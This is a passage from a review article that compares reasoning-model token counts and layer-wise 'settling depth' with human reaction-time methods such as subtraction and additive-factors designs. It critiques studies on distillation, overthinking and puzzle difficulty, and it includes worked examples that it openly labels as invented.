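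Hu and Wang conclude that the setting caps reasoning length, and that training determines how many tokens the model writes below the cap. This may be right, but on arithmetic, a cap that the model never reaches would produce the same data as a setting that has no effect.

Even a setting that worked perfectly might have left the correlation alone. Hu and Wang correlated the logarithms of token counts and reaction times. If high effort doubled every trace, each logarithm would increase by the same amount:

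log(2L) = log 2 + log L

where L is the original length. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change a correlation. The model could therefore fill half of every trace with padding and still match human times exactly as well as before. A stable correlation is what one would expect if the effort setting left real reasoning intact, but also if it added useless text in proportion.

### Models that copy another model's reasoning

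Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Hu and colleagues studied six models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, that had learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1's traces. They compared each with a counterpart that had learned to follow instructions but had not been trained on those traces.

| Models | Mean correlation with human time | Average accuracy (%) |
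|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9 |
| Six counterparts without distillation | 0.53 | 85.7 |
| Six distilled models | 0.34 | 90.0 |

The distilled models answered more problems correctly than their counterparts, but their reasoning length matched human time less well. The paper's title refers to this kind of failure with a Chinese saying about a man who tries to copy the elegant walk of the people of Handan and forgets how to walk himself. The distilled models' distribution of tokens across problems also correlated only weakly with R1's, at 0.32 compared with 0.39 for their counterparts, although the difference could be due to chance.

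This counts against Vankov and colleagues' explanation. If a model could acquire human-like reasoning lengths by imitating longer solutions to harder problems, the distilled models should have acquired them from R1. Hu and colleagues argue that the resemblance comes from reinforcement learning instead, because that training preserves long traces only if they help the model reach correct answers.

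That is a plausible account of R1, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The distilled models were smaller than R1 and started from other developers' models. The researchers also counted only the reasoning trace for the distilled models but the whole response for their counterparts. The counterparts also reached 0.53 without the training that supposedly produces the resemblance. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model by reinforcement and another by imitation, and count their tokens the same way.

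Hu and colleagues also propose a "linear inflation law". They divided each model's average token count by its accuracy and found that the result was about 2.44 times as high for the distilled models as for their counterparts. They take this to mean that distillation multiplies response length by a fixed factor, however hard the problem is.

A fixed multiplier can't explain the weaker correlation, however. If a distilled model wrote exactly 2.44 times as many tokens as its counterpart on every problem, the logarithms would again all shift by a constant, and the correlation with human time would still be 0.53. Since it fell to 0.34, distillation must have lengthened some responses proportionally more than others, a difference that the average multiplier of 2.44 doesn't show.

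### Judgements without a correct answer

Most of the seven tasks have answers that a program can check, like the problems developers use to train reasoning models. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty When Reasoning About Content Moderation Dilemmas* (Davidson, 2025, revised 2026) uses a task with no correct answer. For each of 15 pairs of invented social media posts, 1,854 people decided which post was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. Six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the same pairs.

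When both posts contained the same slur, people took about 31 per cent longer to decide, and the models wrote more tokens, from 51 per cent more for Gemini to 306 per cent more for Qwen 3.5 9B. This is better evidence than a correlation across existing problems, because Davidson varied the wording of the posts in advance. Similarity in offensiveness caused the increase in both people and models. The posts were of similar length, so the extra time and tokens can't simply reflect more text to read.

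Davidson grants that the models may merely have learned to write more about ambiguous comparisons. But he points out that they are unlikely to have memorised answers to these posts, and that many reasoning models learn from rewards as well as examples. He also cites a study that found a similar relationship in abductive reasoning, where the task is to choose between alternative hypotheses.

For individual decisions, the correlation between human reaction time and reasoning length was 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson grouped the decisions by the combination of slurs in the two posts, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Leaving out the pairs with identical slurs reduced it to between 0.72 and 0.88.

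Averaging can produce a rise this large without any change in the underlying relationship. Suppose that difficulty contributes a variance of 1 to both measures, and that everything else (distraction, reading speed and so on) contributes a variance of 24 to human time and 0.44 to reasoning length. For single decisions, the correlation is

1 / √(25 × 1.44) = 0.17

Now average the decisions in groups of 100 that are all equally difficult. The variance from everything else is divided by 100, and the correlation becomes

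1 / √(1.24 × 1.0044) = 0.90

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows that a model's token count hardly predicts how long a particular person will take over a particular decision, while the second shows that people and models find the same kinds of decision difficult on average. De Varda and colleagues also used average human times, so their correlations describe problems rather than individual people, and Smith and Little's warning about group averages applies to those correlations too.

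Davidson's experiment also illustrates how one effect can fit two accounts of the process. He proposes that people compare the slurs first and consider other features only if the slurs don't settle the matter, so an identical pair requires an extra operation. Alternatively, people might weigh all the features together in a single operation that takes longer when the totals are close. Replies and "like" counts appeared more often in summaries of Gemini's reasoning when the slurs were identical, which fits Davidson's proposal. But more features might also appear in a longer trace if the model weighed everything together.

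### Time spent on success and failure

Average human reaction time and a model's average reasoning length can increase by the same factor on harder problems even when people and the model respond to difficulty differently. Suppose that people solve an easy problem in 20 seconds. On a hard one, half of them succeed after 60 seconds and the other half give up after 30, for an average of 45. A model solves the easy problem in 200 tokens. On the hard one, half of its attempts succeed after 300 tokens and the other half fail after 600, for an average of 450. Both averages increase by a factor of 2.25, even though failed attempts are shorter than successful ones for people and longer for the model.

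Wang (Han-yu Wang, not Hu's co-author) looked for this kind of difference in the data that de Varda and colleagues had released. The analysis compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem, so that hard problems couldn't produce a difference merely by being both slow and error-prone. These are the results when Wang analysed people and models separately, converted from logarithms to percentages:

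| Task | Successful human attempts, compared with failed ones | Successful model traces, compared with failed ones |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive reasoning | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On ARC, the difference in length between successful and failed attempts clearly ran in opposite directions for people and models. The same was true on intuitive reasoning, but the human difference was small enough to be due to chance. On relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both. But when Wang analysed people and models together on the 58 relational problems they shared, the models' successful traces were shorter than their failed ones. That analysis assigned each problem a single level of difficulty, which depended mostly on the much larger human sample. Each model made only five to eight mistakes on the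 task, so it is unclear which analysis to believe.

The comparison is also limited because the data contain one trace per model for each problem. The model figures therefore compare a model that solved a problem with other models that failed it, and they don't show that any one model writes more when it is about to fail. The human data don't identify the participants, so some of the quick failures may come from people who hurried through every problem.

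For people, part of the difference in time between successful and failed attempts on ARC reflects the number of actions they took. The slowest quarter of failed attempts involved a median of 79 edits to the grid, compared with 16 for the fastest quarter, and controlling for the number of actions roughly halved the time difference. The models' failed traces contained more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length.

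Wang explains these patterns with a stopping rule. A person or model should continue as long as

E[V(next) − V(now)] > κ

where V is the value of the best answer available, E is the expected value and κ is the cost of another step. People may stop early because they expect little improvement or because their time is costly. A model may continue because its training taught it to expect progress, or because the training rewarded features of long responses for their own sake. Wang proposes an experiment to find out whether the extra text helps: assign token budgets at random, collect many responses to each problem and measure how accuracy changes.

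The stopping rule, like a model's checking habits, complicates research on stages. Two systems with identical stages could take different amounts of time because one stops sooner. Different stopping rules could also hide a difference in stages by making the total times equal.

### Different stages, the same order of difficulty

Any two quantities that increase with difficulty will put problems in the same order. Suppose a person solves a relational problem by adding one premise at a time to a mental picture, taking 4 seconds for each. A model uses 20 tokens to restate each premise, 15 to draw an inference and 10 to check it. With three premises, the person takes 12 seconds and the model writes 135 tokens. With five, the person takes 20 seconds and the model writes 225 tokens. The correlation between time and tokens is exactly 1, although the person repeats one operation and the model cycles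 through three.

A model's reasoning length could predict human reaction time equally well even if the model performed no relevant operation in its trace. The model might find the answer in a single forward pass, estimate how hard the problem looks and then write 45 tokens of filler for each premise, in which case dividing the trace into stages would be meaningless.

The correlation can also be very high when an additive-factors test would give opposite results for the person and the model. The human times below are the invented ones from the digit-naming task, where degrading the digit and requiring an unfamiliar response had additive effects. The token counts are for a model given a task with two corresponding difficulties.

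| Condition | Person (ms) | Model (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither difficulty | 400 | 100 |
| First difficulty only | 450 | 150 |
| Second difficulty only | 480 | 180 |
| Both difficulties | 530 | 300 |

The two columns correlate at 0.97, the same as de Varda and colleagues found across their seven tasks. In the model column, however, the first difficulty adds 50 tokens alone and 120 when the second is present, an interaction of 70 tokens. Sternberg's method would therefore support two separate stages in the person but not in the model. The correlation does not show this difference because it mainly reflects the increase in both columns from top to bottom.

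## Controlled experiments: changing the problem and counting reasoning tokens

A correlation across existing problems can't show which feature of a problem makes a reasoning trace longer. To find out, researchers have to change one feature and keep the rest the same. Several studies have done this, more or less strictly, with sums, sentences, mazes and puzzles. Many kinds of difficulty lengthen traces, but most of these studies vary only one factor at a time, and Sternberg's test requires varying at least two together.

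### Harder sums

Hu and Wang's study of effort settings also compared easier and harder arithmetic problems. It contrasted addition with subtraction, sums without a carry with sums that need one, problems using two numbers with problems using three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit numbers. Each contrast was tested in numerals and in words, on two sizes of gpt-oss at three effort settings. The models wrote more tokens for the harder problems in 47 of the 48 comparisons. In the exception, the smaller model wrote almost the same number for both.

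The effort setting barely affected the length of arithmetic traces, so the 48 comparisons are really 16 comparisons made three times. Even so, their direction is very consistent. Vankov and colleagues used only 12 sums, so they could easily have missed a small effect of the number of digits.

Adding operands, the change most like lengthening Sternberg's lists of digits, had a large effect in both formats. Carrying had a smaller effect. People took significantly longer on sums with a carry when the sums were in numerals (p = 0.007) but not when they were in words (p = 0.26). The larger model's token counts showed a similar pattern, which Hu and Wang take as evidence that reasoning length follows fine differences in how hard problems are for people.

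The pattern could also bear on stages. If one stage reads the numbers and another adds them, the format should affect only the reading and the carry only the adding, so a carry should cost the same in both formats. But an effect that is significant in one format and not in the other doesn't show that the two effects differ. The human t statistics, which divide each effect by its standard error, were 2.80 and 1.13. If the two effects were independent and had equal standard errors, the test of the difference would be

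(2.80 − 1.13) / √2 = 1.18

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.24, so even the human data give little evidence of an interaction. Hu and Wang did not test for one, in people or in models. They also compared separate sets of sums instead of matched versions of the same sum. Each model solved each sum only once per setting, always choosing the most probable token, so the data can't show how much the length varies between attempts at the same sum.

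### Confusing sentences and irrelevant passages

Matched versions of the same problem give a cleaner comparison. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 114 garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards the wrong grammatical structure, and a control version of each. In "While Anna dressed the baby played", readers first think Anna dressed the baby. Each sentence came with a question about what happened. In each of five runs, the model used on average 200 to 300 more tokens on the garden-path versions than on the controls, and every confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

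Another 48 pairs used sentences such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did", which sounds fine but makes no coherent comparison. These added more than 1,000 reasoning tokens.

It's less clear what the extra tokens were for. The control sentences were simple, yet their traces often ran to about 1,000 tokens and sometimes 3,000. The traces for the confusing sentences also repeated more of their own phrases. Because some of the added length came from repetition, it shouldn't be read as the duration of a grammatical operation.

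The same study shows how misleading it can be to subtract one token count from another. The researchers asked 100 factual questions, each with a passage of text. Responses averaged 199 tokens when the passage contained the correct answer, 219 when it contained a false one and 1,311 when it was irrelevant. The difference of 1,112 tokens between the irrelevant and correct conditions can't be attributed just to recognising that a passage is irrelevant, because the two tasks differed from start to finish. With a correct passage, the model could simply repeat the answer, whereas with an irrelevant one it ended by saying that it didn't know in 94 per cent of cases.

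### Repeating an operation

A safer kind of subtraction repeats an operation that is already in the task. In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 question templates in mathematics, science, language and code, and made 30 versions of each. Version N required the model to apply the same rule N times, for example to update a grid of numbers. The rank correlation between N and average reasoning length was above 0.96 for ten of the eleven models and 0.875 for the weakest. On the language questions, the weakest model's reasoning tended to get shorter as N increased.

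A rank correlation measures only order, so lengths of 100, 110, 500 and 510 tokens for problems of one to four steps would give a perfect 1, even though the third step adds 39 times as many tokens as the second. Sternberg's evidence for a serial scan was stronger because each extra digit added about the same amount of time, 38 milliseconds. The corresponding analysis for a model would be to fit a straight line to each template's token counts and check for departures from it.

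In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect the number of reasoning tokens to grow at least linearly with problem size on some tasks. They use a simplified mathematical description of a language model, in which each forward pass can carry only a limited amount of information from earlier text to later text. One task is to decide whether a string of n binary digits contains more ones than zeros. They prove that solving it requires a number of reasoning tokens that grows at least in proportion to n. If the trace is too short, there are two strings with different answers that give the model identical information at every step, so it must get one of them wrong.

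GPT-5.2's traces grew roughly linearly on this task and two others, and performance fell substantially when the researchers set the token limit too low. This is good evidence against the idea that a trace is always filler around an answer the model already has. However, the proof sets only a minimum, and the models often wrote much more than it requires. The slope therefore reflects both necessary work and extra writing, so dividing tokens by digits doesn't give the length of one counting step.

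### Two questions in one

Donders's subtraction can be applied directly to reasoning length. If a model uses 500 tokens on question A and 1,200 on A and B together, then B should account for 700, and the model should also use 700 on B alone. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 250 pairs of mathematics problems. The problems in each pair came from different branches of mathematics, so that work on one wouldn't help with the other. The models answered each problem separately and then both in one prompt, eight times each.

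The researchers measured the departure from additivity as

mean of |L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B)| / mean of (L(A) + L(B))

where L is the average reasoning length. If the lengths added up exactly, the result would be 0. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.53 across the eleven models, and most pairs cost less than the sum of their parts. Three of the models scored about 0.48 on pairs of common-sense questions, so the failure isn't peculiar to mathematics. Rewording the prompt made little difference.

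Some of this departure must be noise, because random errors don't cancel out when absolute values are averaged. Suppose that each problem takes 2,000 tokens on average with a standard deviation of 1,000, and that the lengths of the two solutions are independent and add up perfectly. With eight responses to each prompt, the measure would still be about 0.14. For chance alone to produce 0.32, the standard deviation would have to be about 2,300, more than the average length. Noise also wouldn't explain why most pairs fell short. A signed average with a confidence interval would have shown more directly whether the departure was more than noise.

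Shared overhead could reduce the tokens needed for a pair of problems without any change in the solutions. If every trace has a 100-token introduction, a joint trace contains it once instead of twice. But one of the examples shows a much larger reduction. The first problem is to count the possible assortments of six cookies from three kinds, and the second is to find the remainder of a polynomial. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2,177 tokens on the first, 3,547 on the second and 732 on both together. It always solved each problem alone, but got the pair right only a quarter of the time. In a joint trace that Zhang and colleagues print, the model checked nothing and added up eleven numbers incorrectly.

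Subtraction would give the polynomial a length of 732 − 2,177 = −1,445 tokens, an impossible result like the negative response-choice times in some later versions of Donders's experiment. Külpe's explanation fits well. The second question changed how the model approached the first, so the insertion was not pure. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* contains a similar result for pictures made of typed characters. The model's responses averaged 9,000 characters when it drew one object, such as a dog, and 7,200 when it drew a hybrid, such as half dog and half shark. This evidence is weaker because there were only four single objects and six hybrids, and most of the hybrids used objects that were not among those four.

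Adding a second task can also change the result of the first. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, scattered small sums between the words of sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and asked the models who had blended whom. They included a control that Donders's experiments lacked, in which the sums were present but the model had to ignore them. For GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, having to solve the sums reduced accuracy mainly on implausible sentences, for most of the grammatical constructions. These models apparently relied more on plausibility and less on grammar. For four other models, the mere presence of the sums had much the same effect as solving them, so without the control, an experimenter would have attributed the effect in all seven models to the extra task.

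Developers can also train a model so that its reasoning length on a joint problem is closer to the sum of its lengths on the separate problems. Zhang and colleagues trained four models on correct responses from a larger model, choosing those whose joint length came closest to that sum. The small model's departure from additivity fell from 0.53 to 0.31. On the cookie and polynomial pair, its joint traces grew to 4,300 tokens and its accuracy rose to 88 per cent. Its average score on six sets of mathematics and science problems rose from 47.6 to 52.4 per cent, while a version trained on randomly chosen correct responses scored 49.3 per cent.

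This result is useful for developers, but it makes stages harder to infer from reasoning length. Training on a few thousand examples made the lengths more additive even though the questions stayed the same. Whether two lengths add up therefore depends partly on how a model has learned to control the length of its reasoning, so the test could give different results for two models that need the same operations.

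### Mazes and familiarity

Problems can be hard because they need many steps or because they are unlike anything in the training data. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tried to separate these causes by training a model from scratch on mazes. They solved 500,000 mazes with A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. The model learned to reproduce the complete record of each search, followed by the path. The number of operations A* needs exactly measures a maze's difficulty.

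On new mazes of the same type, the model found a correct path 80 per cent of the time, and its traces were visibly longer when A*'s were longer. On mazes built by a different method, this relationship disappeared. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), which covers related experiments, gives a correlation of 0.02 for unfamiliar mazes. On grids with no walls, the model solved only 5 of 100, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

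Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data, not how much computation it needs. The experiment supports this for their model, which had about 380 million weights and was trained only to imitate search records. Reasoning models have much broader training and usually learn from rewards for correct answers, so they may behave differently. Palod and colleagues' model also failed on 95 of 100 empty grids, so its trace lengths there are weak evidence of how it would treat an easy problem it could solve. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, cites evidence that reasoning models can distinguish easy from hard problems in their early layers and adjust how much they reflect, though imperfectly.

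Large numbers take longer to multiply, but they also appear less often in training text. An experimenter could separate these two effects by including multiplications that are unusual but easy, such as 70,003 × 10. If those also lengthen the reasoning trace, at least part of the effect of large numbers is due to unfamiliarity.

### Puzzles that become too hard

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023. They collected 25 responses at each size of each puzzle, from models including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

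Reasoning length increased with puzzle size, then began to fall close to the size at which accuracy collapsed, although the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. The fall was greatest in o3-mini and smallest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Donders's terms, giving the models an explicit algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi deleted the operation of finding a method, but this didn't change the size at which accuracy collapsed.

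*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) cites other researchers' objection that the models failed because the full answer exceeded their token limit, not because they lacked the ability to solve the problem. If writing a move takes 8 tokens, a solution for 13 disks takes about 65,500, which is more than the 64,000-token limit. A model might well cut its reasoning short if the full answer can't fit. But failures began at around eight disks, where the 255 moves would take only about 2,000 tokens, so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

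*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points to another reason for the fall. In its experiments, a model worked through the Tower of Hanoi in smaller stretches, and total tokens dropped from eight disks upwards. A run that fails in its first stretch ends there, however hard the whole puzzle is. If a puzzle has ten stretches of 1,000 tokens each, a complete solution would take 10,000 tokens, while a failed run on a harder puzzle that ended after one stretch of 1,500 would take only 1,500. The number of tokens per stretch is a steadier measure, and it rose with difficulty as long as the model could still solve the puzzle.

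Newer models still show both halves of the pattern. The linear growth in GPT-5.2's token counts on counting and similar tasks is an example of the first half. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) tested eight models on spatial puzzles at five levels of difficulty. Token counts rose more clearly with difficulty when the models took one step at a time than when they answered in one go, but writing more didn't reliably make them more accurate.

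*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorts difficult mathematics problems into four levels. On failed attempts, average output fell from 101,700 tokens at the easiest level to 73,900 at the hardest for Claude Opus 4.6, from 79,100 to 54,800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because these figures cover only failures, a growing share of unsuccessful attempts can't have caused the decline. The models also switched strategies more often per thousand tokens as difficulty rose, which suggests that they abandoned each approach sooner. Output didn't fall for every model; over all attempts, Kimi K2.6 averaged 59,200 tokens at the easiest level and 64,100 at the hardest.

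This matters for an additivity test because the condition that combines both difficulties is the most likely to exceed the level at which a model stops reasoning early. Traces in that condition would then be too short, and the two factors would seem to interact, as they do when impatient people respond early in the hardest condition.

### Overthinking

Shojaee and colleagues checked every solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed in its reasoning traces. On simple puzzles, the model often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. On moderately hard puzzles, the right solution tended to come late, after several wrong ones.

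*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* shows that reasoning length can be only loosely connected to success. The model multiplied numbers of up to six digits correctly whether its trace was short or long. With numbers of seven to eleven digits, accuracy rose with trace length, peaked and then declined. On school mathematics problems, its traces averaged 1,388 tokens, and the researchers could cut the output almost in half with little loss of accuracy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tests whether models can work out what other people believe, found that extra reasoning hurt performance on complex problems but neither helped nor hurt on two simpler sets.

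If half of a reasoning trace is unnecessary, its total length is a poor measure of how long the necessary operations take. Researchers can instead split the trace where the correct solution first appears, as Shojaee and colleagues' data allow. A factor that lengthens only the text after that point affects when the model stops, not how it solves the problem.

### A complete additive-factors design

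No published study appears to have run a complete additive-factors test on reasoning length. The closest ones vary several factors together but measure success instead. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tests all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, and defines an interaction as a departure from the sum of the separate effects on performance. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that the effect of adding rules depends on the length of the text the model has to apply them to. But if factors affect separate steps, their effects on success rates should multiply rather than add, as in Schweickert and colleagues' memory experiment.

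The following design is an illustration, and all its results are invented. The experimenter writes 150 word problems like Weng's and makes four versions of each, combining clear or confusing wording with small or large numbers. All four versions need the same kind of expression, and their prompts contain the same number of tokens. Prompt length is worth controlling. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), it had a correlation of 0.67 with human reaction time, and the researchers had to remove its influence statistically.

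The experimenter also supplies the first word of every trace. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that traces for school mathematics problems were longer when they began with "Okay" or "Alright" than with "To" or "First", even when the researchers forced each opening on the same questions. If confusing wording made "Okay" more common, it could lengthen the whole trace, including the calculation. The experimenter runs a pilot to check that the model solves nearly all the problems in every condition and never comes close to the token limit.

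The model then answers each version 20 times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Here are two possible sets of average lengths:

| Condition | Additive in tokens | Additive in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Clear wording, small numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Confusing wording, small numbers | 150 | 150 |
| Clear wording, large numbers | 200 | 200 |
| Confusing wording, large numbers | 250 | 300 |
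| Interaction in tokens | 0 | 50 |
| Interaction in natural logarithms | −0.18 | 0 |

In the first set, confusing wording adds 50 tokens whatever the numbers. This would happen if setting up the problem took 40 tokens, or 90 with confusing wording, and the calculation took 60, or 160 with large numbers. On a logarithmic scale the same data interact, because confusing wording adds 50 per cent to the length with small numbers but only 25 per cent with large ones:

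ln 250 − ln 200 − ln 150 + ln 100 = −0.18

In the second set, confusing wording adds 50 per cent to the length for both small and large numbers, so the interaction is 50 tokens on the original scale but zero on a log scale. Suppose the model solves the problem in steps, large numbers increase the number of steps from two to four, and confusing wording increases the length of each step from 50 to 75 tokens. The four lengths are then exactly 100, 150, 200 and 300 tokens. The two factors change different things, but they act on the same stretch of text, so there aren't two successive stages.

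Hu and Wang and the study of abductive reasoning both analysed the logarithms of token counts. This is reasonable for a correlation, but a test for an interaction on the same logarithms would count the first set of results as evidence against stages, but not the second. An experimenter with thousands of responses can instead analyse the raw counts and estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the problems.

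To decide whether an interaction is negligible, the experimenter sets bounds in advance, say ±10 tokens, a fifth of the smaller effect. Suppose that the true interaction varies between problems with a standard deviation of 20 tokens, and that the variances of the lengths in the four conditions add up to 19,000. The standard error of the average interaction is then

√[(20² + 19,000/20) / 150] = 3 tokens

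The 90 per cent confidence interval extends about 5 tokens on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 2 tokens gives an interval from −3 to 7, which lies within the bounds, so the test passes. The experiment needs 12,000 responses and about 2.1 million tokens. Doubling the number of problems would reduce the standard error to 2.1 tokens, but doubling the responses to each problem would reduce it only to 2.4, because more responses to the same problems can't average out the differences between problems.

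Additive means could also come from alternate pathways. Suppose that half the responses use a method that only confusing wording lengthens, from 100 tokens to 200, and the other half use a method that only large numbers lengthen, from 100 to 300. The means are again 100, 150, 200 and 250. The variances around each problem's average tell the two accounts apart:

| Condition | Mean length | Variance with independent stages | Variance with alternate pathways |
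|---|---|---|---|
| Neither difficulty | 100 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Confusing wording | 150 | 4,300 | 6,100 |
| Large numbers | 200 | 5,200 | 13,600 |
| Both | 250 | 5,900 | 6,100 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | −10,000 |

With 3,000 responses per condition, the standard error of the interaction in the variance would be about 260 for the stage model if the lengths were normally distributed. Some real traces are very long, which could make the standard error several times larger, but an interaction of −10,000 would still be obvious.

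This test can work even if a long set-up tends to go with a long calculation, as long as the covariance between the two lengths is the same in all four conditions. The covariance then adds the same amount to every variance and cancels out of the interaction. If it changes between conditions, which can be checked from the segment lengths, the variance test can fail even though the stages are separate.

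## Measurements inside the forward pass: the layer at which an answer settles

Reasoning length is a count of forward passes, so it can't be used to measure what happens within one. A model that completes "The capital of Poland is" with a single token has a reasoning length of zero, yet it must identify the country and recall its capital. In an open-weight model, researchers can look for these operations layer by layer and treat the layer at which the answer settles as a kind of reaction time. Experiments of this kind have mostly varied one factor at a time, and nobody appears to have crossed two factors within a single model to test whether their effects on depth are additive.

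### Reading a prediction early

The last step of a forward pass multiplies the vector in the residual stream by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities. In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist applied the same step to the vectors from earlier layers. This is the logit lens:

scores after layer l = W × h(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, usually rescaled first, and W is the model's own output matrix.

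A survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), points out that the lens assumes an intermediate vector is already in the format the output matrix expects. Suppose a vector has only two numbers, and the first is the amount by which the score of "Warsaw" exceeds that of its only rival. After layer 12 the vector is (0, 5), and layer 25 moves the 5 into first place, giving (5, 0). The lens then gives "Warsaw" a probability of 50 per cent after layer 12 and 1/(1 + e^(−5)), or about 99 per cent, after layer 25. But the model had already computed the answer by layer 12, and layer 25 only changed its format.

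The tuned lens adds a translator for each layer, which researchers train to make the early prediction match the final one:

scores after layer l = W × (A(l) × h(l) + b(l))

In the example, a translator that swaps the two numbers would give 99 per cent after layer 12. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens over others until the very end of the network. A change in the lens's predictions therefore doesn't show that the model has revised a belief in light of new evidence.

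A trained translator might introduce errors of its own, for example by learning to guess common words. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens on four open-weight models. In one, Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75 per cent of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. To check whether the lens was responsible, they trained new translators and reduced the most frequent token's influence on the training by a factor of 1,000. That token still dominated the early predictions, so the early layers probably do favour common words.

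Either lens can show that information is present at a layer, but not that later layers use it. To test whether they do, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the answer changes.

### From probabilities to a settling depth

The next step is to choose a rule for deciding when a prediction has settled. The table gives invented probabilities, in per cent, for the answer that a 32-layer model eventually gives to four versions of a question. The versions differ in whether the fact is rare in the training text and whether there is a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois.

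| Layer | Neither difficulty | Rare fact | Tempting rival | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 18 | 60 | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| 20 | 92 | 55 | 40 | 20 |
| 22 | 95 | 91 | 60 | 35 |
| 24 | 97 | 94 | 92 | 55 |
| 26 | 98 | 95 | 95 | 70 |
| 28 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 80 |
| 30 | 98 | 97 | 97 | 92 |
| Depth at a 50% threshold | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Depth at a 90% threshold | 20 | 22 | 24 | 30 |

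With a threshold of 50 per cent, a rare fact adds two layers whether or not there is a rival, so the effects are additive. With a threshold of 90 per cent, it adds two layers without a rival and six with one. So the same forward passes would count for or against separate stages depending on the threshold. An experimenter should fix the threshold in advance and also report the result at several others.

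The probability of the eventual answer can also cross the threshold more than once. If it passes 50 per cent at layer 14, drops to 20 per cent at layer 18 and passes 50 per cent again at layer 22, the first crossing gives a depth of 14 and the last gives 22. Only the last crossing fits a definition of depth as the layer after which the prediction no longer changes.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use the first crossing. They compare the whole probability distribution after each layer, p, with the final one, q, by means of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

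D = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. D runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no token in common. A token's settling depth is the first layer at which D is 0.5 or less.

A threshold of 0.5 is generous, because if the last layer is certain of a token, D falls to 0.5 as soon as an earlier layer gives that token a probability of about 30 per cent. Chen and colleagues also tried thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, which correspond to probabilities of about 58 and 10 per cent. Settling depth was less closely related to accuracy at 0.25 than at 0.5.

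### Stopping at the settled layer

With early exit, settling depth determines when computation stops. After some or all layers, the program reads out a prediction and checks its confidence. If the most probable token has a probability above 90 per cent, for example, the program outputs it and skips the remaining layers. Suppose a full pass through 32 layers takes 20 milliseconds and the checks take no time. At the 90 per cent threshold, the four conditions in the table would take 12.5, 13.75, 15 and 18.75 milliseconds.

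Researchers calculate settling depth after a full pass, by comparing each layer's prediction with the final layer's. An early-exit rule is applied before the final prediction is available. If "Chicago" reaches 91 per cent at layer 14 and that meets the threshold, the program outputs it, even if a full pass would have ended with "Springfield". A lower threshold therefore saves time but causes more errors, just as people make more errors when they answer hastily.

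Stopping early on one token can also affect later tokens. They draw on the vectors of earlier tokens at every layer, so the program has to fill in the layers it skipped, for instance by copying the last vector it computed. A factor that changes the stopping layer of one token could therefore change the processing of the next.

Gupta and colleagues tested what a model would output if it stopped at an earlier layer, but they did not build a model that stops early to save time. At layer 10, the top prediction matched the final one almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

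### Which tokens settle late

The same contrast appears in the layer at which a prediction settles. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that words such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. The layer at which a word became the top prediction for the last time followed the same pattern.

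They also measured how models recall facts whose answers have one, two or three tokens, such as "New York City". In Pythia-6.9B, one-token answers appeared at around layer 15. In three-token answers, the first token appeared at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is easy to predict.

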